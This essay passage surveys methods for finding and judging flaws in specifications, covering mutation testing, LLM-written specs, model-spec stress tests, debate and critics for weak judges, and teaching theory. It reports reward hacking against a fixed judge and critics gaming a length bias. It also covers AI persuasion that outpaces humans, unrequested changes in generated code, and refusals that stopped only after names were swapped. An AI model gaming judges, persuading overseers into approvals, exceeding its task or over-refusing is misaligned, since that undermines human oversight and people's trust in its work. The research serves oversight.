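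This makes it hard to measure how well language models write specifications. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models, the newest from late 2025, to write specifications for the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of small Python exercises. The models wrote in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant. Each problem came with an average of about 756 correct input-output pairs and with ten wrong ones, which the team produced by changing an operator in a correct program.

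A specification passed if a language model could prove that the specification accepted all the correct pairs and could not prove that it accepted any of the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the most passes, with 46 out of 164 (28.05%), and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the fewest, with two.

These scores probably understate how well the models write specifications. Human experts also wrote a specification for every problem, and the best prover, again Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could prove that the specification accepted all the correct pairs for only 50 of the 164 (30.49%). The machine-written specifications scored almost as well, so most of the failures among the highest-scoring models may be due to the prover. Yang and colleagues stress that a failed proof can mean either a bad specification or a weak prover.

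The wrong pairs eliminated no specifications from any of the six models. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that, on simple problems, a specification that accepts all the right answers is usually tight enough. But the test was rather lenient. A language model first judged whether the specification accepted a wrong pair, and the team skipped the proof if the model's answer was no. A mistaken judgment could therefore have let an overly permissive specification through.

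### Damaging the program

Mutation testing usually alters the program instead of its output. A tool makes one small change, such as swapping a plus for a minus or deleting a statement. The verifier then checks the altered program, called a mutant, against the unchanged specification. If the mutant still passes, the specification may be too permissive.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives an example of a weak specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. Deleting the block that adds elements to the result makes the program always return an empty list, yet Dafny still verifies it. The authors ran their tool, which makes 40 kinds of change, on 794 Dafny programs from real projects. They inspected by hand 284 surviving mutants, which are changed programs that still verify, and found five weak specifications.

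That is 57 surviving mutants for every weak specification, although several mutants can expose the same flaw. The main nuisance is that some mutants survive because the change doesn't affect the program's behavior. If $x$ is a whole number, for example, replacing "$x > 0$" with "$x \ge 1$" changes nothing, so no specification could reject the mutant without also rejecting the original.

Silva and colleagues automated much of the sorting by running the original program and each surviving mutant on the same inputs. If the two programs' outputs differ, the mutant isn't equivalent, and the specification permits both outputs for the same input. The mutant and the input together form a certificate that anyone can recheck.

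One example is a function that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition requires only that the answer isn't negative. The tool replaced the whole function with a mutant that always returns 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. The mutant returns 0, which leaves a step of 463, but both results satisfy the postcondition.

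The ladder function comes from VeriEquivBench, which had wrongly labelled the function's specification strong. Among the benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong turned out to be weak. People were more reliable. In a collection of 218 methods labelled by hand, the certificates contradicted 20 labels, and in 19 of those cases someone had labelled a weak specification strong.

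Verified systems outside benchmarks have similar gaps. Silva and colleagues describe other researchers' study of IronFleet, a formally verified distributed system. IronFleet's code prevented it from executing the same request twice, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled the protection with a small patch, and the broken version still passed verification.

Let $A_S(x)$ be the set of outputs that the specification allows for input $x$. Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if $A_S(x)$ contains exactly one output for every permitted input, weak if it contains more than one for some input, and infeasible if it is empty for some input. This definition works well for the ladder, but it makes even the repaired common-elements specification weak, because `[2, 3]` and `[3, 2]` are both allowed. A second permitted behaviour only matters if someone would object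 to it. A useful specification for a warehouse robot, for example, has to be weak in this sense, since the robot should be free to choose its route.

A strong specification can also be wrong. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, the user may want `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, which keeps one 2, or `[1, 3, 4]`, which drops both. A specification that allows only one of these answers is strong, even if the user wanted the other. If the programmer misread the request and wrote both the program and the specification to match that misreading, mutation won't reveal the problem, because it starts from a program that already contains the mistake.

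Specifications can also be tested on real bugs instead of artificial ones. In *Breaking the Myth*, Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025) tested machine-written postconditions on historical bugs in Java projects, using both the buggy and the corrected code. Postconditions from their small fine-tuned model held on the corrected code for 43% of the methods and exposed the bug in about 11%.

They also describe a flawed postcondition from an earlier method. The function turns a tooltip into part of a web page, and the postcondition requires the output to contain the tooltip's text. For the tooltip `Hello <World>`, correct code must replace the angle brackets with special codes, or the browser will treat them as markup. They criticise the postcondition for accepting code that omits this replacement. It also rejects code that makes the replacement, because the output then no longer contains the original text.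 One test with an angle bracket would have exposed both problems.

### Looking at what the specification permits

Someone who has a specification but no program can use a tool to generate examples of what the specification permits. Alloy, a language for specifying how things relate to each other, comes with an analyser that generates small examples satisfying a specification and draws them as diagrams. People who know the subject but can't read formulas can look at these examples and point out any that the specification should rule out.

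The examples are more useful if the person asks for something specific. A tool asked for any permitted run of the warehouse robot might return an hour of the robot standing still in an empty building. If someone asks for a permitted run in which the robot touches a person, the tool will probably return the case of the pinned worker, as long as the world model represents contact. But someone who thinks to ask about contact is already close to finding the flaw. Alloy also searches only for examples up to a size that the user sets, so a search limited to three robots won't find a problem that needs six.

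People can also write the examples first and use them to test the specification later. Positive examples, which the specification should accept, reveal where it is too strict, and negative examples, which it should reject, reveal where it is too permissive. Writing them by hand is tedious, so Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, had GPT-5 write them from plain-English requirements. They used 43 requirements from four teaching exercises, for which students had submitted thousands of wrong specifications over the years.

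One requirement is that only students can be enrolled in courses. GPT-5 wrote a positive example in which a student is enrolled, and a negative one in which a professor who isn't a student is enrolled. If someone mistakenly writes that every student must be enrolled in some course, the negative example reveals the error, because the specification accepts an example it should reject. But the most common mistake among students doing the exercise was to write that no professor may be enrolled. This passes both tests because neither example includes a person who is both a professor and a student, which the exercise allows.

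The tests missed an average of 38.10% of the wrong specifications with one positive and one negative example per requirement, but only 6.43% with five of each. When the prompt included several worked examples in Alloy, 247 of the 258 test examples that Cunha and Macedo requested were valid (96%). With no worked examples, only 46% were valid, mostly because GPT-5 got Alloy's syntax wrong.

The 6.43% figure makes GPT-5 look somewhat better than it is, because it covers only the 35 requirements for which all ten examples were valid. GPT-5's misunderstandings were mostly about a few requirements that people also find confusing, such as the rule that a professor cannot teach colleagues. GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, but in the exercise it meant professors who teach a course together. Many students had made the same mistake. If one of them had asked GPT-5 for tests, it would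 probably have produced some that supported the misreading and rejected the correct specification.

### Comparing candidates

A distinguishing input is a behaviour on which two candidate specifications disagree, such as the robot driving away from someone behind it. An easy way to get candidates to compare is to have a language model formalise the same requirement several times.

If a user asks to remove duplicates from a list of numbers, one draft specification might keep a single copy of each repeated number and another might drop repeated numbers altogether. A solver can then find the shortest list for which the two drafts require different outputs, such as `[1, 1]`. The user only has to choose between `[1]` and an empty list. The tool TiCoder questions programmers in roughly this way.

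Drafts from the same model are likely to share mistakes, which comparing the drafts can't reveal. In Cunha and Macedo's study, GPT-5 misread "colleagues" in all three of its runs, so three drafts from it might well have agreed and been wrong. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar method for written labelling rules. Several language models apply the rules to real conversations, and people study the cases where the models disagree. The paper recommends using models from different companies, because models from the same family share biases and their agreement is weak evidence. Models from different companies may still all misread a word like "colleagues", which confuses people as well.

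### Trying to break written rules

In an adversarial search, someone tries to find behaviour that the specification permits but should forbid. For example, a person asked to hurt someone with a robot that never exceeds 0.5 metres per second near people would probably think fairly soon of the rack, which injures people by stretching them slowly. AI systems can now do this search on a large scale, and systems that optimise against a specification sometimes do it without being asked.

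The largest published attempts to find counterexamples concern model specifications, the documents in which AI developers describe how their language models should behave. The results carry over only partly to formal specifications, because model specifications are written in natural language. No verifier can check a chatbot against them, and what they permit is partly a matter of interpretation. But they have similar faults, including rules that contradict each other and situations that no rule settles.

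*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for these faults by generating situations in which two values conflict. It drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and used language models to write user requests that put each pair in tension. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. It also generated versions of each request that leaned towards one value or the other. After refusals and incomplete results were removed, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

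They gave scenarios to twelve models and treated disagreement between the models as a sign of a problem in the specification. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The disagreement on a scenario is the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value divides the models more. If six models score 1 and six score 5, the disagreement is 2. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5. Of about 300,000 varied scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

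Models from different companies may disagree only because the companies want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also examined five OpenAI models, all trained to follow OpenAI's published Model Spec. Three language models judged whether each answer complied with the spec. By majority vote, the judges found that all five answers violated it in 9.7% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed little. If five quite different answers all seem to violate the spec, there may be no answer that complies.

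Five badly behaved models or three confused judges could also produce these results without a contradiction or gap in the specification. The judges agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give examples of contradictions, such as requests for information with both a legitimate research use and a possible harmful one, where the instruction to assume good intentions conflicts with the safety rules. They don't report how many contradictions or gaps were confirmed, so the 70,000 scenarios are candidates for further checking.

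Searching for disagreement between models also misses flaws in the specification that every model handles in the same way. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that the refusal conflicts with passages in the Model Spec about presenting any point of view. Whether or not they are right, a search for disagreement would not have found this case.

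A later study, *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026), searched the text of a specification instead of examining models' behaviour. It split the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules and sorted them into 32 groups by topic. A language model then searched each group for pairs of rules that contradict each other. To report a pair, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, argue that no response could satisfy both, and explain why nothing else in the document resolves the conflict.

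The search produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one case, a developer asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed straight into another program. Under one rule, the model should return the translation without comment, but under another, it should point out false premises. In a second case, local law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to mention the omission, while the Model Spec requires it to tell the user. Xie and colleagues sent all five to OpenAI, whose staff responded positively and began discussing them internally.

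Requiring an argument for each report made a large difference. When the same model searched the same groups without having to give one, it reported 221 contradictions, of which three were real. Most of the others turned out not to be contradictions once a reviewer read the exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document. When Xie and colleagues simply gave a model the whole document and asked for contradictions, none of those it reported were real.

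Two written rules that contradict each other are like an infeasible specification: they are too strict, because in some situation they permit nothing. A search for contradictions can't find the opposite flaw, where the rules permit something terrible because nobody wrote a rule against it. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) explains why such gaps are so hard to find in the documents that define network protocols. Readers can look for a contradiction in the text, but they notice a gap only when they consider a particular message and state that the text doesn't cover, and there are far too many combinations to try one by one.

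AI searchers also miss some cases because their safety training makes them refuse requests. Zhang and colleagues found that models refused to write many of the high-risk scenarios, so serious biological and chemical dangers are underrepresented in their collection. Xie and colleagues found that commercial models often refused to analyse the Model Spec in depth until the team replaced company and model names with invented ones. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models they tried, blocked most of their requests. Such refusals are sensible when a stranger asks, but they mean that AI searchers test least in some of the areas where a flaw would do the most harm.

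All these methods produce candidate flaws that someone has to judge. A requirement that never applies may be a harmless leftover from an older warehouse, and a surviving mutant may be a good program. Even when a gap in a protocol is real, reviewers have to decide whether to add a missing rule or narrow one that is too loose.

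## Deciding whether a finding is a flaw

A search of the warehouse rule might turn up a run in which the robot creeps to within 20 centimetres of a worker's back, waits there for a minute and drives on. The rule permits this, but whether it should depends on what the specifiers want, so one of them has to look at the run and decide.

Lahiri argues that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". A program can't take the user's place, because a program that gave the right verdict on every possible run would itself be a formal description of $I$, and the only way to check it would be to ask the specifiers about its verdicts. The same is true of a language model that predicts what people would say. It could save the specifiers a lot of work on easy cases, but it would be a flawed specification wherever it predicted wrongly.

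Machines can still do most of the work that supports the verdict. A verifier can confirm that the run is possible in the world model, and a program can search the regression set for a similar run that someone has already judged. Machines can also choose which cases people should judge.

### Asking about the right examples

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes how TiCoder works. The tool prompts programmers with questions about what they want, and it shows how much a few well-chosen questions can achieve.

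1. A programmer describes a function in English. A language model writes several candidate programs and several candidate tests, each of which pairs an input with a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that splits the programs most evenly. Its score for a test is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger, so an even split scores 1 and a test that every program passes scores 0.
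3. The programmer says whether the test should pass, should fail, or uses an input that the function was never meant to handle.
4. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer, then asks about another test.

If a test splits the candidate programs evenly, either answer from the user removes about half of them. In an example from Lahiri, a user asks for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder presents a test in which `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` give `[2, 2]`. The user rejects it, and TiCoder removes every program that keeps repeated elements.

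Fakhoury and colleagues tried this on 15 people, who each did three small Python tasks with a different assistant for each. Every task came with five programs, four of them buggy, and the participant had to say which program was correct, if any. Participants got 40% of the tasks right with an ordinary assistant that listed the programs. They got 84% right with the version of TiCoder that asked them to mark two tests as pass or fail, and they reported less mental effort. A third assistant showed only the input and asked participants to supply the output. They got 64% right, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the ordinary assistant.

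The original paper lists six participants from industry and nine from academia, although Lahiri describes them as professional developers. A more important limit is that the researchers told participants what each function should do and scored their answers against a reference solution. The study therefore measured how well people apply someone else's intent, whereas people who judge a warehouse robot also have to decide what the robot should do.

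Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on two large sets of programming problems, using the reference solution instead of a person to answer the questions. Within five questions, the chance that the top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. They treat this as an upper bound because people sometimes misread questions.

A verdict can go wrong in at least four ways. The judge may make a careless mistake, have no settled view (or disagree with other judges), or know too little to see the harm. Someone may also talk the judge into the wrong answer.

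### Slips

One task in the TiCoder study was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For `[1, 2, 4, 6]`, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the output 0 agreed that it should pass. When participants had to supply the output, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that if TiCoder had proposed 3, some people would have accepted that too.

One wrong verdict ruins the result, because every correct program contradicts it and TiCoder discards them all. At best, the user then notices that none of the remaining programs is right. In a longer refinement loop, a wrong verdict can also prevent convergence. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question they are unsure about.

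One remedy is to ask several people and take the majority answer, which works only if their errors are independent and each person is right more often than wrong. If each judge independently errs 20% of the time, a majority of three errs about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. But in the missing-number task, half the participants gave the same wrong answer, so a majority vote among people like them would be as likely to be wrong as right, however many voted.

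### Cases nobody has settled

Problem 154 in HumanEval is to write a function that checks whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. The description doesn't specify what should happen if the word to look for is empty. The benchmark's solution returns "true", which is the usual convention among programmers, but "false" is a reasonable answer too. Someone who asked for this function may well have no opinion until the question comes up, and may then decide on the spot.

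The definition of $I$ assumes that a specifier who fully understands a word will give one fixed verdict on it. But a specifier can fully understand the empty word and still not care about the verdict, or answer "true" one day and "false" the next. When several people judge, they may each have a firm view and disagree. For example, a worker with years of experience around robots may be happy for one to pass 30 centimetres away, while a new colleague is not.

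A vote among these workers would show how many hold each view, but not that the minority had made a mistake, which is what a vote on the missing-number task is supposed to show. Someone with the authority has to choose a rule, and until then the specifiers should record the run as undecided instead of guessing. The specification can forbid undecided behaviours in the meantime, though this may make it stricter than necessary.

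### Harm the judge can't see

Suppose an AI system redesigns the warehouse's storage racks to fit in another row of pallets. The drawings keep every shelf within its load limit, and a simulation of a quiet day shows no problems. But the new racks naturally sway once every two seconds, and on busy days a robot crosses a floor joint beside them every two seconds. Each jolt adds a little to the sway, as small pushes do to a child's swing, until a rack comes down. A structural engineer would know to check for this, but the warehouse manager sees neat drawings and approves them.

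The manager would have rejected the design if he had understood it, so the design lies outside $I$ and he was wrong to approve it. Asking ten warehouse managers wouldn't help, since all ten would approve it.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides some real examples from code that language models wrote for Ansible, a language for configuring computers remotely. In one task, the code had to set an environment variable, which is a named setting that other programs read. Some of the generated code looked for an existing line to replace by searching for the variable's name without the equals sign that follows it. Code meant to set `key` could therefore overwrite a different variable called `keys`, although it works correctly on a computer that has no such variable.

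In another task, the code had to lock a user's password. One generated program did this by editing the system's password file directly, where a mistake could do serious damage. It locked the password but also changed the rules for when the user had to reset it, which nobody had requested. A person who knows exactly what they want but knows little about Linux would probably accept both programs.

For this reason, Councilman and colleagues' tool, Astrogator, asks the user to confirm a formal query in terms close to plain English instead of judging the code. A verifier then checks the code against the query. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. This helps because the user judges a statement at their own level of understanding. But Councilman and colleagues expect the query to leave out part of what the user wants, since people never write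 all of it down. A program can therefore satisfy the query and still do something the user would reject. The manager could likewise confirm "every shelf stays within its load limit" without thinking about sway.

### Being talked into it

The AI system that produced a design will often be the one that describes it to the specifier and gives reasons to approve it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such systems have become, using four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds about British policy questions. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers and champion debaters, many of whom could win cash bonuses.

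The AI systems were more persuasive than every human group. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Listeners were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up.

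These figures measure opinions on policy, so they don't apply directly to judgments about a robot's behaviour. A specifier who watches the robot pin a worker against a rack has seen the harm and will probably be hard to persuade that the behaviour is acceptable. The manager looking at the rack design is much easier to sway, because he knows only what someone tells him about it.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect also faded, from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. Judging important cases again after a few months might therefore catch some bad verdicts, but the racks would already be installed by then.

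### Giving the judge a critic

If a judge hears only one side, one remedy is to add an AI critic that looks for problems. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with AI systems in every role. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only the first model defend its own answer.

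The critic helped in three of the five model pairs tested and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well it handles right and wrong answers, rose by 14 to 16 points (7 points for one pair with a simpler prompt). Most of the improvement came from the judge no longer approving wrong answers.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the work far less often with a critic than without one. These judges took the critic's word and summarised it. Five pairs is a small sample, and since both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show how much each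 one matters.

The condition about checking explains why the form of a criticism matters. If a critic gives an input on which a program fails, a weak judge can work through that input and see the failure. But suppose the critic tells the warehouse manager that the rack's natural frequency matches the rhythm of the traffic, and the designer replies that damping in the joints makes this harmless. The manager can't evaluate either claim, so he may believe whichever expert is more fluent. A better critic would show him a simulation in which the rack falls over. He can judge that easily, although he still has to trust that the simulation is accurate.

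Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This is useful for specifiers who have hundreds of findings to review.

### Training against a judge

A judge that does well against an AI system not trained against it may do badly against one that has learned its weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve maths problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, judged its answer correct. The researchers had the true answers but used them only for measurement.

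Without a critic, the model soon learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Its reward kept going up while its accuracy went down. The researchers then trained the same model to play the critic as well, with a reward for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with peaks of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it using the true answers. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because nobody can tell when to stop training without knowing the true answers, and a method that peaks and then declines is therefore dangerous.

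In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit, which they set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different experiments. Kenton and colleagues think that players in this kind of training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

Limiting length helped here and in the persuasion experiments, where it removed the AI systems' advantage over trained debaters. But the limit also keeps a critic from explaining anything complicated, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A critic may need more than 150 words to explain to a warehouse manager why a rack will collapse.

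### Debate with human judges

People are the final judges of a specification, so experiments with human judges matter more here. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 507 participants. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Participants chose the statement they believed, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

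| What participants had to go on | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with answers combined by vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

A single AI advocate didn't help, which isn't surprising, because the researchers assigned it the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Debate helped, but 57.6% accuracy is only about eight points better than guessing. The people who read debates also started ten points below those who heard one advocate, so they had more room to improve.

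Confident judges were more often correct. Of everyone who judged a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. This is another reason to let specifiers answer "undecided" and to send those cases to someone else.

Judges should probably record their verdicts before they talk to each other. Group discussion after the debate left people's accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.0% before and 62.2% after. For panels of AI judges all running the same model, requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When these panels discussed a case without having to agree, judges in a correct minority changed their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority did.

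Letting AI models judge the debates and saving people for the hard cases would be cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges. When they gave the AI judges no beliefs in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

All the experiments with critics and debates used questions with known answers, because otherwise the researchers couldn't have scored them. The results are good evidence about whether a judge can recognise a bug or a false statement. They are much weaker evidence about cases like the empty word, where a debate could give the user the arguments for "true" and "false" but couldn't make either one correct.

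### Writing the specification twice

Another remedy avoids the judge for as long as possible by accepting a specification when several drafts from a language model agree on it. The drafts may share a mistake, just as GPT-5 misread "colleagues" every time. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications that one model wrote, eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position exists. Only five were correct, so a vote would choose the mistaken version.

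Dai and colleagues' solution is to make the model write the specification in two languages that divide the problem up differently. Take the rule "if a person is near, the robot is slow". One language might have one piece for "if a person is near, then ___" and another for "the robot is slow". The other language might have separate pieces for "if ___ then ___", "a person is near" and "the robot is slow". The rule takes two pieces in the first language and three in the second, so the model can't simply copy the structure across. They call such a pair of languages contrapuntal, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies.

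A program builds the two languages from fragments of ten first drafts. The model then writes ten specifications in each language, and the method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

Dai and colleagues tested this with three model settings on an extended version of HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of competition problems. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the right outputs in their tests and rejected those of every buggy program. In relative terms, the share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher on HumanEval and 42.9% higher on LiveCodeBench than with the best simpler method. Even under a lenient standard that allows some solver timeouts, between 50% and 81% of the accepted specifications were correct, depending on the model and benchmark.

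The method achieves this largely by accepting no specification for most tasks. It accepted one for only 30% of the HumanEval tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. This is often preferable, because a task without an accepted specification goes to a person, while a wrong specification can lead to a faulty program being accepted with a proof that it meets that specification.

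Using two languages reduces shared mistakes only modestly. When two specifications were both wrong, the chance that they were wrong in the same way fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on LiveCodeBench. In 38.9% of its 216 failures, the method accepted something wrong. Dai and colleagues note that the specifications in both languages come from the same first drafts, so they can inherit the same errors.

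Disagreement between the languages can be more useful than agreement. On the problem with the empty word, the model's ordinary specifications mostly required "true". When it wrote in the two new languages, eight of ten specifications in one required "false", while all ten in the other required "true". This disagreement gives the user a specific question about a case the description left open. Dai and colleagues say that only the user can answer it.

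Agreement between translations also can't reveal a mistake in the original English. If the specifiers forgot to mention contact, the solver can prove two faithful translations equivalent even though both permit the pinning.

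## When a refinement loop converges

Even with perfect verdicts, the specifiers might never reach a specification that needs no more repairs, or might need more verdicts than anyone has time to give. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have studied a closely related problem in which a learner tries to work out a hidden set by asking questions about it. In a refinement loop, the hidden set is $I$ and the specifiers answer the questions.

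### Two goals

A loop converges exactly if it reaches $S = I$ after finitely many revisions. Safety doesn't require $S = I$. For example, the warehouse rule limits only speed, so it permits the robot to throw a pallet over a fence. This flaw doesn't make the robot less safe, because a robot with four wheels and a lifting fork can't throw anything.

Let $R$ be the set of behaviours that a given system is able to find and produce. A specification is sufficiently safe for that system if nothing in both $R$ and $S$ lies outside $I$:

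$$R \cap S \subseteq I$$

A specification that permits nothing meets this goal immediately, so the specifiers also have to check whether the robot can still do its job. The goal depends on the system too. If someone fits the robot with an arm, $R$ grows and the missing rule about throwing starts to matter.

### Finding one distance

Suppose the specifiers are sure about everything in the warehouse rule except the distance. The robot may drive fast when the nearest person is at least $d$ centimetres away, where $d$ is a whole number from 1 to 1,024, so the candidate class contains 1,024 specifications. Suppose the right value is 400, but nobody knows this yet.

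Someone who knew the value of $d$ could teach it with two examples that together rule out every other value: driving fast is acceptable at 400 centimetres but not at 399.

Without such a teacher, the specifiers can find the value by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. If they accept a run in which the robot drives fast at 512 centimetres, $d$ is at most 512, which eliminates half the candidates. If they then reject a run at 256 centimetres, $d$ is between 257 and 512. Ten verdicts are always enough, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

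*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses the same kind of problem to compare ways of learning. The learner's error shrinks roughly like $1/n$ with $n$ random examples and like $1/2^n$ with $n$ well-chosen questions, while a teacher needs only two examples.

Many refinement loops repair whatever flaw the search returns instead of choosing their questions. Suppose such a loop starts at $d = 1$ and always makes the smallest repair that forbids the reported behaviour. If the search returns a run in which the robot drives fast 1 centimetre from someone, the loop raises $d$ to 2. If the next run is at 2 centimetres, the loop raises $d$ to 3. Continuing this way, it needs 399 rounds to reach 400, and it would need 1,023 if the right value were 1,024. If the search had returned the run at 399 centimetres first, the same repair rule would have reached 400 in one round.

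The specifiers can have a sufficiently safe rule long before they know the exact distance. After three verdicts have each halved the set of candidates, 128 remain. If the robot follows the strictest of these in the meantime, its rule is never too permissive and is at most 127 centimetres too strict.

### What the search has to guarantee

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) classifies the questions a learner can ask about a hidden set. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one element belongs to the set. The specifiers answer this kind of query when they give a verdict. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole candidate set and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the oracle returns an element that is in one set but not the other.

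*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) distinguishes correctness queries from counterexample queries. A correctness query returns a counterexample whenever the candidate is wrong, so the candidate is right if none is returned. A counterexample query may return nothing because the search missed a counterexample that exists.

A verifier can often answer a correctness query about whether a system satisfies $S$. But a search for flaws in $S$ relative to the intent $I$ is only a counterexample query, because nobody can judge every behaviour on which the two might differ. Angluin similarly thinks it may be unreasonable to expect human experts to answer equivalence queries correctly. She suggests checking the candidate against randomly drawn cases instead, which can show only that it is probably close to correct.

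Even with this guarantee, the loop can take many verdicts. Suppose the warehouse floor has 1,024 panels and exactly one is too weak to carry the robot. Each candidate specification forbids one panel, so there are 1,024 candidates. If the specifiers judge one panel at a time, each verdict of "acceptable" eliminates only one candidate, so they may need 1,023 verdicts. They can't speed this up by halving the set of candidates each time, because each verdict covers only one panel.

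Angluin proves that no strategy can do better in the worst case, even one that can also make equivalence queries. If the learner proposes that panel 37 is the weak one, the oracle can reply that panel 37 is fine, which again eliminates only one candidate. Her proof is for hidden sets with one member, but it applies to the panels if "permitted" and "forbidden" are swapped.

Suppose an oracle could always find a run that a candidate wrongly permits, and the learner proposes that panel 37 is the weak one. If that's wrong, the oracle can only return a run in which the robot crosses the weak panel, which solves the problem in one round. A search that can miss the weak panel doesn't guarantee this.

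### How many examples it takes to be sure

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how hard a class is to teach. For each candidate $c$ in a class $C$, they take the shortest list of judged examples that fits $c$ and no other candidate. The teaching dimension is the length of the longest of these lists:

$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min_{T \text{ identifies } c} |T|$$

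The class of 1,024 distances has a teaching dimension of 2. The class with exactly one weak panel has a teaching dimension of 1, because the teacher only has to show that panel giving way.

Adding one more candidate for the warehouse, that no panel is weak and nothing is left to fix, raises the teaching dimension from 1 to 1,024. To teach that candidate, the teacher has to show every panel holding, because any panel left out might be the weak one. Goldman and Kearns show that the teaching dimension is never more than the number of candidates minus one, which is the value reached here. They also show that whenever a class reaches this maximum, removing a single candidate lowers the teaching dimension to 1.

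Jha and Seshia present the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of examples a loop needs. The bound holds if the loop has to identify the answer from examples alone. Their theorem also covers equivalence queries, but with those it fails for the panels. A learner can propose that no panel is weak, and the oracle either confirms this or returns the weak panel, so one counterexample is always enough. Specifiers have no oracle that can confirm that a specification matches their intent, so the bound applies to them in full.

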